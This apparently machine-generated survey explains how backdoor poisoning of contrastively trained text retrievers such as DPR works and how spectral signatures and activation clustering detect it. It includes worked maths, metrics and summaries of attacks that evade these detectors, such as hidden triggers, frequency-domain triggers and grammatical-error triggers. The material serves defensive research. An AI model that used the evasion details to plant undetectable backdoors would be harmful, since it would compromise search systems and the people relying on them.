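# Spectral signatures and activation clustering in contrastively trained text encoders

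## Backdoors in text retrievers and the idea of finding them in representations

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern. Attackers usually plant one by slipping altered ("poisoned") examples into the training data. Two methods for finding those examples are spectral signatures, proposed in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), and activation clustering, proposed in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). With either method, the defender runs the training data through the trained network, collects the vectors it computes internally for each example (its representations), and checks whether a small group of them stands apart from the rest. Much of the methods' appeal is that the defender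 doesn't need to know the pattern, which only the attacker knows.

Both teams worked with classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. Much text search now uses networks that output no labels and instead learn to place matching texts close together and non-matching texts far apart. Whether poisoned examples also stand apart in these networks' representations has to be tested separately.

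### Text encoders and dense retrievers

A text encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector is the text's representation, or embedding. A dense retriever is a search system that ranks passages by the similarity of their vectors to the query's vector.

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely used text retriever, DPR. It has two encoders, one for questions and one for passages. Both start as copies of the language model BERT, and each outputs a vector of 768 numbers. The score of a question and a passage is the dot product of their vectors, which is found by multiplying the numbers at each position and adding up the results. Because a passage's vector does not depend on the question, the operator can compute all the passage vectors once and store them in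 an index, so only the question needs encoding at search time. Karpukhin and colleagues indexed about 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each.

Unlike keyword search, dense retrieval doesn't need a question and its answer to share words. The DPR paper gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which a passage about the "villain" Sauron can answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR placed a passage containing the answer among its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions. BM25, the standard keyword-ranking formula, did so for 59.1%.

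A classifier has one representation per training example at whichever layer the defender picks. A DPR training example is a pair of texts, so it has two representations, which come from different networks. This difference from a classifier matters for detection.

### The contrastive loss

The training data for a retriever consist of queries, each with a passage that answers it. Contrastive training adjusts the encoders so that a query scores high with its own passage and low with others, the negatives. The usual objective is the InfoNCE loss, which takes its name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For a query $q$ with matching passage $p^+$ and negatives $p^-_1, \dots, p^-_n$ it is

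$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(q,p^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s(q,p^+)/\tau) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s(q,p^-_j)/\tau)}$$

where $s$ is the similarity score and $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive constant. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right passage in a multiple-choice question with $n+1$ options. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one. Karpukhin and colleagues use the dot product for $s$ and no temperature, which amounts to $\tau = 1$. Many other versions, such as the one in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), use cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) together with a temperature.

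Suppose the matching passage has cosine similarity 0.8 with the query, one negative has 0.6, another has 0.2, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1. The three exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 7, so the matching passage gets 88% of the total and the loss is about 0.13. Each training step lowers a negative's score in proportion to its share of the total, so at a low temperature nearly all of the push falls on the negatives closest to the query. Here, the passage at 0.6 is pushed down more than fifty times as hard as the passage at 0.2.

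The choice of negatives has a large effect on what the encoder learns. In-batch negatives are the passages that belong to the other queries in the same training batch. They add almost no computation, because the encoder has to compute their vectors anyway. DPR's main experiments used batches of 128 questions, so each question had 127 in-batch negatives. Hard negatives are passages that resemble the query without answering it. Karpukhin and colleagues used BM25 to find passages that share many words with the question but do not contain the answer. Their best model combined in-batch negatives with one such passage per question.

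### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned pairs

A retriever for a household-advice website might be trained on pairs such as the query "how long do tulips bloom" and a passage about tulips. Someone with access to the training data could add the made-up word "quillop" to that query and replace the tulip passage with one about the history of umbrellas. They could then do the same to a few hundred other queries, always using the same word and passage. After training, the retriever would handle ordinary queries normally but return the umbrella passage for any query containing "quillop".

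The made-up word is the trigger. Each altered query and its umbrella passage form a poisoned pair, and the learned link between the word and the passage is the backdoor. An ordinary test of search quality will miss it because the test queries won't contain "quillop".

The umbrella pairs are dirty-label poisoning, because the attacker changed which passage goes with the query. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger but keeps the correct pairing. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction for image classifiers, based on whether the attacker falsified the label. For a retriever, the clean-label version would put "quillop" into both the tulip query and the tulip passage. The passage still answers the query, so a person checking the pair for accuracy would find only a stray word wrong.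 But the encoders can learn to match any two texts that contain the trigger, whatever the texts are about.

In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor of this clean-label type in DPR, using ordinary grammatical mistakes as the trigger. These mistakes take many forms and also occur in unpoisoned text, so the backdoor is much harder to detect than one triggered by a single odd word repeated hundreds of times.

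### What a defender can inspect

The defender, who trains or runs the search system, can examine the training pairs, the passages in the search corpus, and the incoming queries.

A poisoning attack enters the model through its training pairs, and spectral signatures and activation clustering began as tools for cleaning training data. A defender who finds the poisoned pairs can delete them and retrain the model. A false alarm removes one clean pair, which usually matters little in a large training set.

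The search corpus is the collection that the retriever ranks, and it need not overlap with the training data. An attacker may plant passages there for the backdoored retriever to return, as Long and colleagues did. A corpus filter that wrongly removes a clean passage makes it impossible to find, which is worse than losing a training pair.

The trigger appears in incoming queries. A defender who inspects them must decide whether to flag each one as it arrives, and a false alarm affects a real user. A defender who downloaded a finished model and never saw its training data has only the corpus and the queries to work with.

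These collections can have very different poisoning rates within a single attack. In their main experiment, Long and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training pairs and planted 10,000 passages in the corpus of 21 million, a rate of 0.048%, or about 400 times lower. A poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which collection it describes. The defences they tried were filtering corpus passages, either by their probability under a language model or by the length of their vectors, and paraphrasing queries. They did not try to find the poisoned training pairs.

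### Why a backdoor might show in the representations

The argument for looking inside the network comes from research on classifiers. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a traffic-sign classifier from earlier work. The attacker puts a sticker on pictures of stop signs, labels them as speed limits and adds them to the training set. The trained network then labels both real speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs as speed limits. It bases the label on features typical of speed-limit signs in the first case, and on the features of a stop sign together with the sticker in the second. Chen and colleagues reasoned that this difference should be visible in the network's activations, the values that its units take on for a given input.

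They checked this on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews by plotting the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. In each poisoned class, the poisoned and clean examples formed two distinct clusters. An unpoisoned class of film reviews showed no such split. Activation clustering therefore divides each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect.

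Tran and colleagues also argue that training should widen the gap. A trigger alone predicts the target label very well, so training strengthens the network's response to it and moves the poisoned examples further from the clean ones. In their test with 5,000 correctly labelled images and 500 poisoned ones, the two groups were hard to tell apart in the raw pixels but separated in the learned representations, along the direction in which the vectors vary most. The trace that poisoned examples leave along that direction is the spectral signature, and the method scores every example by its position along the same direction. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) use the term differently in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, for patterns in the weight matrices of small add-on modules for language models, which they measure without running the model on any text.

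Li and colleagues use the term "latent separability" for the underlying assumption that poisoned and clean examples occupy different regions of representation space. This separation has been observed in many attacks on classifiers, but it is not guaranteed. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that triggers that vary between examples may not produce a strong cluster, and that an attacker who knows about the defence can design poisoned examples to imitate the activation statistics of clean ones.

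A retriever might differ from a classifier because contrastive training has no fixed target label under which poisoned examples collect, and Long and colleagues describe it as providing weaker supervision than a classification loss. Li and colleagues compared supervised and contrastive training on images. They found that poisoned examples were well separated from clean examples of the target class after supervised training but largely overlapped with them after contrastive training.

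### Measuring a detector

As a made-up example, suppose a training set has 10,000 pairs, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector flags 575 pairs as suspicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean pairs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All pairs | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned pairs that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean pairs that it flags, 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned, 80 of 575, or about 14%.

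Recall alone is not evidence that a detector works. A detector that ignores its input and flags each pair with probability $f$ will flag, on average, $100f$ of the 100 poisoned pairs and $9{,}900f$ of the 9,900 clean pairs, so its recall and false positive rate are both $f$. At $f = 80\%$, it matches the recall in the table. Its precision is 1% for any $f$, the same as the poisoning rate. A detector is informative only to the extent that its recall exceeds its false positive rate. If its recall is lower, deleting the pairs it flags raises the poisoning rate.

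Most detectors score each example, and the defender flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC (also written AUROC). Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that random flagging traces the diagonal and has an AUC of 0.5, while a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) used the AUC to evaluate spectral signatures and activation clustering after fitting both, without class labels, to a text retriever's query embeddings.

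An AUC well below 0.5 means that the scores separate the two groups, but the poisoned examples score lowest. A researcher who knows which examples are poisoned can reverse the ranking and report a success. A defender without that knowledge would remove the highest-scoring examples, which are mostly clean.

The AUC is also unaffected by the relative sizes of the two groups, because recall and the false positive rate are each calculated within one group. This is a limitation for poisoning, where the attacker's examples are usually a small minority and precision depends on the balance. In Saito and Rehmsmeier's example, a classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 has a precision of 0.6 when the two groups are equal in size and 0.33 when the group to be detected makes up a quarter of the data.

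The effect is larger at realistic poisoning rates. The detector in the table has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If the number of poisoned pairs increases from 100 to 2,000 in 10,000, the 20% rate that Long and colleagues used, it flags 1,600 poisoned pairs and 400 clean ones, and its precision rises from 14% to 80%. With only 10 poisoned pairs in 10,000, it would flag eight of them and about 500 clean pairs, or roughly 60 false alarms for every poisoned pair it finds.

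## Spectral signatures: scoring examples along the strongest direction of variation

To use spectral signatures, a defender needs the labelled training data, enough computing power to train the model twice, and an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples.

### The algorithm

The procedure of Tran and colleagues has seven steps:

1. Train the network on the full suspect training set.
2. Pick a label $y$ and collect its training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Run each one through the network and record its representation $\mathcal{R}(x_i)$, a vector of $d$ numbers from a chosen layer.
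3. Compute the mean representation $\widehat{\mathcal{R}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{R}(x_i)$ and subtract it from every vector. Stack the results as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $M$.
4. Find $v$, the top right singular vector of $M$.
5. Give each example the outlier score
$$\tau_i = \left((\mathcal{R}(x_i) - \widehat{\mathcal{R}}) \cdot v\right)^2$$
6. Remove the examples with the top $1.5 \cdot \varepsilon$ scores from the class, where $\varepsilon$ is the upper bound on the number of poisoned examples.
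7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, put the remaining examples together, and retrain the network on them from a random initialisation.

The symbol $\tau$ here is the paper's name for the score and has nothing to do with the temperature in the contrastive loss.

Projecting a vector onto a direction reduces it to one number, its position along that direction. The top right singular vector is the direction that maximizes the sum of these squared positions, so the class spreads out most along it. It is also the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, the table of how the $d$ coordinates vary together. The score squares the position because the poisoned group may lie on either side of the mean.

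The factor of 1.5 is a safety margin. If the defender knows that a class contains 50 poisoned examples, the rule removes 75, including at least 25 clean ones. The defender loses more clean examples by not knowing which class the attacker chose. CIFAR-10, a standard small-image dataset, has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. With $\varepsilon = 250$, the algorithm removes 375 images from every class, or 3,750 in all. At most 250 of those are poisoned, so however good the scores are, the false positive rate is at least 7% and precision is at most 7%.

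### The separability condition

Tran and colleagues also analyse when the score should work. In this analysis $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned examples in the class, no longer their number. Let $D$ be the distribution of clean representations, $W$ that of poisoned ones, and $F$ the mixture of the two. The groups are $\varepsilon$-spectrally separable if there is a threshold $t$ such that

$$\Pr_{X \sim D}\left[|\langle X - \mu_F, v\rangle| > t\right] < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{X \sim W}\left[|\langle X - \mu_F, v\rangle| < t\right] < \varepsilon$$

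where $\mu_F$ is the overall mean and $v$ the top eigenvector of the covariance of $F$. In words, less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples lie beyond the threshold, and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples lie inside it.

Their lemma gives a sufficient condition. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the groups are separable whenever

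$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|_2^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the group means. Tran and colleagues call the constant "somewhat arbitrary" and did not try to improve it.

The required gap grows as the poisoning rate falls, for two reasons. One is that clean examples have tails. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, limits the share of examples more than $t$ from their mean in a given direction to $\sigma^2/t^2$. Keeping that share below $\varepsilon$ requires a threshold of at least $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and the poisoned group has to lie beyond it. The other reason is that the poisoned group has to be able to turn $v$ towards itself. With $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$, the covariance of the mixture is

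$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance along the line between the two means. When $\varepsilon$ is small, this is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\|\Delta\|^2$ has to grow like $1/\varepsilon$ to keep the term above the clean data's ordinary variation. Under the lemma's condition, the proof shows that the projection of $\Delta$ onto $v$ keeps at least two-thirds of the squared length of $\Delta$.

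Removing the top $\varepsilon$-fraction can leave poisoned points behind, although Tran and colleagues write that it is "essentially guaranteed" to remove them all. In a class of 1,000 with 50 poisoned examples, the definition allows up to 47 clean examples to lie beyond the threshold and doesn't determine the order of scores beyond it. If those 47 all outscored the poisoned examples, removing the top 75 would catch only 28 of the 50.

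The lemma also assumes that the defender knows the true means and covariances. For a finite sample, the paper raises the constant from 6 to 10 and requires a class size of at least order $d\log n/\varepsilon$, with an unspecified constant factor. If that factor were one, vectors of 768 numbers (the size of DPR's) at a 5% poisoning rate would require roughly 190,000 examples in a class. The method has worked with far fewer, so this requirement limits the proof and doesn't rule out using the method on smaller classes.

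### A worked example

Suppose a class has 1,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned. Both groups have variance 1 in every direction, and their means are 6 units apart. The gap between the means adds $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 36 = 1.71$ to the variance along the line joining them, for a total of 2.71. The variance is 1 in every direction perpendicular to that line, so $v$, the direction of greatest variance, points along it.

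The clean group is 19 times as large as the poisoned group, so the overall mean is 0.3 units from the clean mean and 5.7 from the poisoned mean. A group's average score is the squared distance between its mean and the overall mean, plus its variance. A clean example therefore scores $0.3^2 + 1 \approx 1.1$ on average and a poisoned one $5.7^2 + 1 \approx 33.5$. If both groups are normally distributed, the 75 examples that the rule removes will almost always include all 50 poisoned ones.

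The lemma doesn't cover this easy case, because it requires a squared distance of 120, or about 11 units, and the means are only 6 apart. The requirement is this large because it comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which also holds for distributions with much heavier tails than a normal distribution.

The distance can also stay fixed while the attacker poisons fewer examples:

| Poisoning rate in the class | Variance added by a group 6 units away | Distance the lemma requires |
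|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.24 | 7.7 |
| 5% | 1.71 | 11.0 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 24.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 77.5 |

The middle column matters because real representations don't vary equally in all directions. Suppose the images in the class show two kinds of scene, which gives all examples, poisoned or clean, a variance of 2 along another axis. At a 5% poisoning rate, the variance along the direction separating poisoned from clean examples is larger, at 2.71, and $v$ follows that direction. At 1%, it is only 1.36, so $v$ follows the difference between scenes. The poisoned examples are as far from the clean ones as before, but they no longer score differently, and removing the 15 highest-scoring examples catches, on average, 0.15 of the 10 poisoned ones. The switch happens at a poisoning rate of about 2.9%.

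### Results on image classifiers

In 2018, Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common image network. For each attack, they marked images of one class with a single coloured pixel or a small shape and added them to another class under that class's label. They added 250 or 500 marked images to the 5,000 clean ones in that class, which they call 5% and 10%.

Before removal, the networks gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of the triggered test images in the 16 main runs. One round of removal removed every poisoned image in nine of those runs. The worst run left 57 of 250, a recall of 77%. After retraining, the attack's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned data, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%.

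The method missed poisoned images in the runs where the network had learned the backdoor least well. It left 57 in the run with the 74% attack success rate and none in the eight runs where the attack succeeded on more than 97% of triggered images. This fits the explanation that training amplifies the trigger, and it limits the harm from a miss, since a backdoor that leaves a faint trace may also be weak.

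The measured representations show this mechanism. Adding poisoned planes to the bird class moved the mean by only 6.2 units, when the mean itself was 78.8 units from the origin. But the largest singular value of $M$ rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. If the attack added 500 images, the number that fits these figures, the two group means were about 68 units apart. The method therefore worked at about half the distance of 137 units that the lemma would have required.

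Tran and colleagues also tested whether extra variety among the clean images would hide the trace, as in the example with two kinds of scene. They merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and added poisoned cars to it. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they put poisoned pets into the car class instead, it left at most six poisoned images. These results are encouraging, but a class of cats and dogs varies much less than a collection of texts on every subject.

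Two choices made the test easier than a defender's real task. First, the evaluation used representations from the second-to-last block of the network because the method removed the most poisoned images there on average, but making that comparison requires knowing which images are poisoned. The method also worked on many of the later layers, so this choice may not matter much. Second, the evaluation assumed knowledge of the attacker's target, as Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) point out in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*.

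### Attacks on image classifiers that the method misses

Between 2020 and 2022, other researchers reported attacks on image classifiers that the method largely failed to detect. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) used correctly labeled poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the target class and show no visible trigger. The attacker alters their pixels slightly so that the network's internal features for them resemble those of a triggered image from another class.

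They tried the defence on ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The target class had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. They ran the defence only on that class, which avoided the problem of not knowing the target, and removed the 135 highest-scoring images. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the removed images was poisoned. In the other two, 55 and 8 were.

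Removing 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones. Over the ten pairs, the method caught 63 of 1,000 poisoned images (6%) and discarded 1,287 of 8,000 clean ones (16%). Deleting the flagged images would have raised the average poisoning rate from 11.1% to 12.2%. In most pairs, the poisoned images must have been nearer the middle of the class along $v$ than many clean ones. Saha and colleagues attribute the result to the small separation between the two groups. They also retrained only the last layer of the network, which may have contributed because training could not strengthen the earlier layers' response to the trigger.

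In a later test, Wang, Li and colleagues (*PiDAn*, 2022) removed the highest-scoring 15% of examples from backdoored classes in ImageNet and a German traffic-sign dataset. This caught between 0 and 174 of 400 poisoned images on ten ImageNet pairs, and between 23 and 215 of 800 on three traffic-sign pairs. After retraining, the networks still misclassified more than half of the triggered images in every pair.

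But the ImageNet classes had 800 clean images, so 15% of the class was only 180 images. Even a perfect score could not have caught more than 180 of the 400 poisoned images, whereas Tran and colleagues' rule would have removed 600 images. In the best pair, 174 of the 180 removed images were poisoned, so the scores ranked them very well and the cut-off was too small. In the pair with no catches, the score itself failed. A summary combines these two cases into a single low detection rate, but a defender could fix the first by removing more images.

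Wang and colleagues also examined why the score sometimes fails. For a hidden-trigger attack on traffic signs, they plotted the top two principal components, which are the positions along the two directions of greatest variation, and found that the poisoned and clean examples overlapped. Even a support vector machine, a standard classifier, misclassified many examples when trained on these two components with the true labels. No threshold along those directions could have separated the groups. Their own detector, which also uses a small clean sample, found at least 95% of the poisoned images in the same kinds of attack, so the groups did differ in ways not captured by the leading directions.

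A third attack spreads the trigger over the whole image. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, changed a few of an image's frequency components, the wave patterns that add up to the picture. The change is almost invisible and looks different from image to image. They poisoned 0.4% of the training set and ran spectral signatures on three networks.

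| Network | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 6% | 7.3% |
| ResNet34 | 45% | 6.3% |
| ResNet50 | 33% | 7.2% |

On DenseNet121, the method did no better than random flagging. On the two ResNets, it did better than random, with recall five to seven times the false positive rate, but more than half of the poisoned images remained. Those are probably enough for the attack to work, since Hammoud and Ghanem found that poisoning only 0.2% of CIFAR-10 images gave attack success rates of 66% for ResNet34 and 88% for ResNet50.

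The low overall rate explains little of this, and the kind of trigger seems to matter more. In a training set with ten equal classes, 0.4% of all images is about 4% of the target class, close to the 5% at which Tran and colleagues had good results.

### Scoring along several directions

When the poisoned group does not control the strongest direction, it may still have a strong influence on the second or the fifth. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore score each example along the top $k$ right singular vectors together. If $V$ is the $k \times d$ matrix with those vectors as rows, the score is

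$$s(x_i) = \left\|(\mathcal{R}(x_i) - \widehat{\mathcal{R}})V^\top\right\|_2$$

This is the length of the example's centred vector after projection onto the $k$ directions. With $k = 1$, it ranks the examples in the same order as Tran and colleagues' score, which is the square of this length.

In the class with two kinds of scene, at a 1% poisoning rate, the first direction separates the scenes and the second separates the poisoned group. With $k = 2$, the squared score averages about 38 for poisoned examples and 3 for clean ones, so the defender can find the poisoned examples again. However, each added direction also adds ordinary variation to every score. With all 768 directions of a 768-number vector, the average squared score would be about 804 for poisoned examples and 769 for clean ones. The clean scores would have a standard deviation of about 39, so the difference of 35 would be too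 small to separate the groups reliably. Tran and colleagues similarly found that the two groups overlapped substantially when they used the plain length of the representation as a score.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi developed the extension for models that read the body of a program function and predict its name. Their triggers were pieces of code that never run, either the same piece every time or a random one generated from a small grammar. They argue that such triggers, unlike a coloured pixel, change the structure of the input and so may show up in many dimensions. The models output a sequence of words, so there were no classes to divide the data by, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi scored the whole training set at once.

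In several of their settings, recall was low at $k = 1$ and much higher with more directions, especially at low poisoning rates. However, a larger $k$ sometimes did worse, which makes $k$ hard to choose in practice because a defender has no labelled poison to tune it on. They settled on $k = 10$ as a compromise between performance and the amount of computation.

The choice of representation made an even larger difference. For their recurrent network, which treats a program as a sequence of tokens, using the encoder's final output with $k = 10$ gave recall of 97% or higher in 14 of 16 settings, and 48% and 4% in the other two. For code2seq, which works from the program's syntax tree, the encoder output is an average over many paths through the tree, and using it gave recall between 0% and 32%. They then used code2seq's context vectors, the weighted mixtures that the model computes for each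 word it predicts, and gave each program the score of its most extreme vector. Recall rose to between 93% and 98% at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, and to 34% and 65% in the two settings at 1%.

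## Activation clustering: splitting representations into two groups

Spectral signatures rank the examples in a class but don't show whether the class contains any poison. As Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) note in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, the method only cleans a training set and has no detection step. The activation clustering method of Chen and colleagues divides each class into two groups and then tests whether one of them is poison, so the defender can leave a class alone if it passes.

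### From activations to two clusters

Like the spectral signatures method, activation clustering starts by training a network on the full suspect training set and recording one vector per example, in this case the activations of the last hidden layer. On handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues detected more poisoned examples with this layer alone than when they included earlier layers. They suggest that early layers respond to simple features that have little to do with poisoning.

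The defender then groups the vectors by class and reduces each one to ten numbers, because clustering relies on distances, and in very high-dimensional spaces a point's near and far neighbours are almost equally distant. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the examples' positions are statistically independent. It worked better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Reducing the vectors to six or fourteen numbers gave about the same results as ten.

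The clustering itself is k-means with $k = 2$. The algorithm places two centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to make the total squared distance between vectors and their centres as small as possible:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{2}\ \sum_{x \in C_j}\|x-\mu_j\|^2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the clusters and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ their means. Because $k$ is fixed at 2, the algorithm returns two clusters for every class, including the clean ones. The defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poison.

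### Deciding whether a cluster is poison

Chen and colleagues propose three tests for whether a cluster is poison. The most reliable in their experiments, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the left-out examples. A network that has never seen stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits will usually recognise them as stop signs. Let $l$ be the number of left-out examples the new network assigns to their given label, and $p$ the number it assigns to the other class it predicts most often for them. The cluster counts as poison if $l/p$ is below a threshold, by default 1.

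The test also shows which class the poisoned examples came from, so the defender can correct their labels and continue training. On digits with 33% poison, this repair took 14 passes through the relabelled data, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full set. The drawback, as Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) point out in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, is that the defender has to train two networks per class to run the test, or 20 for a ten-class dataset.

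Comparing cluster sizes takes almost no computation. If the defender believes an attacker can poison at most a certain share of a class, a cluster smaller than that share is suspect.

The third test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For example $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the other cluster. Its silhouette is

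$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

The value lies between −1 and 1, and the score for the whole class is the average over its examples.

Suppose five examples lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11, and k-means separates the first three from the last two. The example at 2 has $a = 1.5$ and $b = 8.5$, so its silhouette is $7/8.5 \approx 0.82$. The average over all five is 0.87. If six examples instead lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with no gap, and k-means separates the first three from the last three, the example at 2 has $a = 1.5$ and $b = 2$. Its silhouette is 0.25, and the average over all six is 0.51.

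Evenly spread data can therefore score well above zero. In ten dimensions the scores are much lower, because a cut along one direction leaves the variation in the other nine unchanged. If a normally distributed cloud has equal variance in all ten directions, cutting it in half gives a silhouette of only about 0.06. Chen and colleagues accordingly recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

They applied the tests to ten classes, each with and without poison:

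| Test | Range in poisoned classes | Range in clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification ratio $l/p$ | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315 |
| Share of class in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Only the reclassification ratio leaves a wide gap between poisoned and clean classes. For cluster size, the gap is one percentage point, between a class of warning signs with 30% poison and two clean digit classes. The silhouette ranges overlap, and the warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. The right silhouette threshold also depends on the network. When Xiang and colleagues raised it to 0.52 to avoid false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 images, the test missed more than half of their 18 attacks on one network.

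### Results on digits, traffic signs and film reviews

For the digits, Chen and colleagues inverted a few pixels in the corner of an image and labelled it as the next digit up. With 10% poison, clustering separated poisoned from clean images with an accuracy of 99.97% and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 99.96%. Clustering the raw pixels gave an F1 score of 15.8%, so the separation came from what the network had learned. On traffic signs, both measures reached 100% at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. At 10% or less, Chen and colleagues could not get the backdoor to work.

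Their text experiment used a classifier that sorts Rotten Tomatoes film reviews into positive and negative. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews, labelled them negative and added them to the training set. Activation clustering perfectly separated the 479 poisoned reviews from the 4,798 genuine negative ones. A summary of the smaller cluster's vocabulary listed the signature next to words such as "good" and "fun", which are odd in negative reviews, so a defender could have found the trigger by reading it.

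This is an easy case for text because every poisoned review contains the same invented word and contradicts its label. The poisoning rate is also high, at about 9% of the class, and the paper reports no detection results for lower rates.

Chen and colleagues also tested classes with a lot of natural variety. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6, and the F1 score was still 99.7%. They suggest that the network didn't need to learn the differences between 7, 8 and 9, since all three carried the same label, but still had to recognise a 4. This explanation depends on class labels, whereas a contrastive encoder is trained to tell individual passages apart, so it is more likely to preserve natural variety.

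### Two clusters in clean data

In the ten clean classes, k-means put between 30% and 47% of the examples in the smaller cluster. A defender who always deleted the smaller cluster would lose that share of every unpoisoned class. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public code library that includes the method, documents an option in its *art.defences.detector.poison* module that marks the smaller cluster as poison. Another implementation, documented under the title *training filtering*, has a size threshold and can apply it only when the silhouette score indicates a good fit.

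A second problem is that k-means can split a poisoned class along some natural difference instead of separating the poisoned images from the clean ones. Xiang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 18 attacks that used faint or tiny patterns, with poison making up 9% to 11% of the target class. They assumed that the defender knew the target class. On a wide network, clustering found 79% to 99% of the poisoned images, and in 14 of the 18 attacks it flagged fewer than 1% of the clean ones. On a narrower network, it flagged between 20% and 45% of the clean images in 16 of the attacks, and recall fell as low as 23%. They attribute this to natural variety within the class, which tends to make k-means form two large clusters instead of isolating a small poisoned group that lies close to the clean images.

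### Combining the detectors on medical images

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, handles the first problem by limiting the size of the cluster that can be flagged. The method reduces the vectors' dimension with PCA, splits each class in two with k-means, and flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. It then converts each example's spectral score into a percentile rank within the class and averages that rank with the example's cluster flag (0 or 1).

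This single-author preprint, dated September 2026, concerns medical images. It uses PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays with two classes, and CIFAR-10 for comparison. The attack adds a bright square to images and gives them the label of one target class. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Dataset | Poison in whole set | Poison in target class | Spectral AUC | Clustering recall | Combined AUC |
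|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

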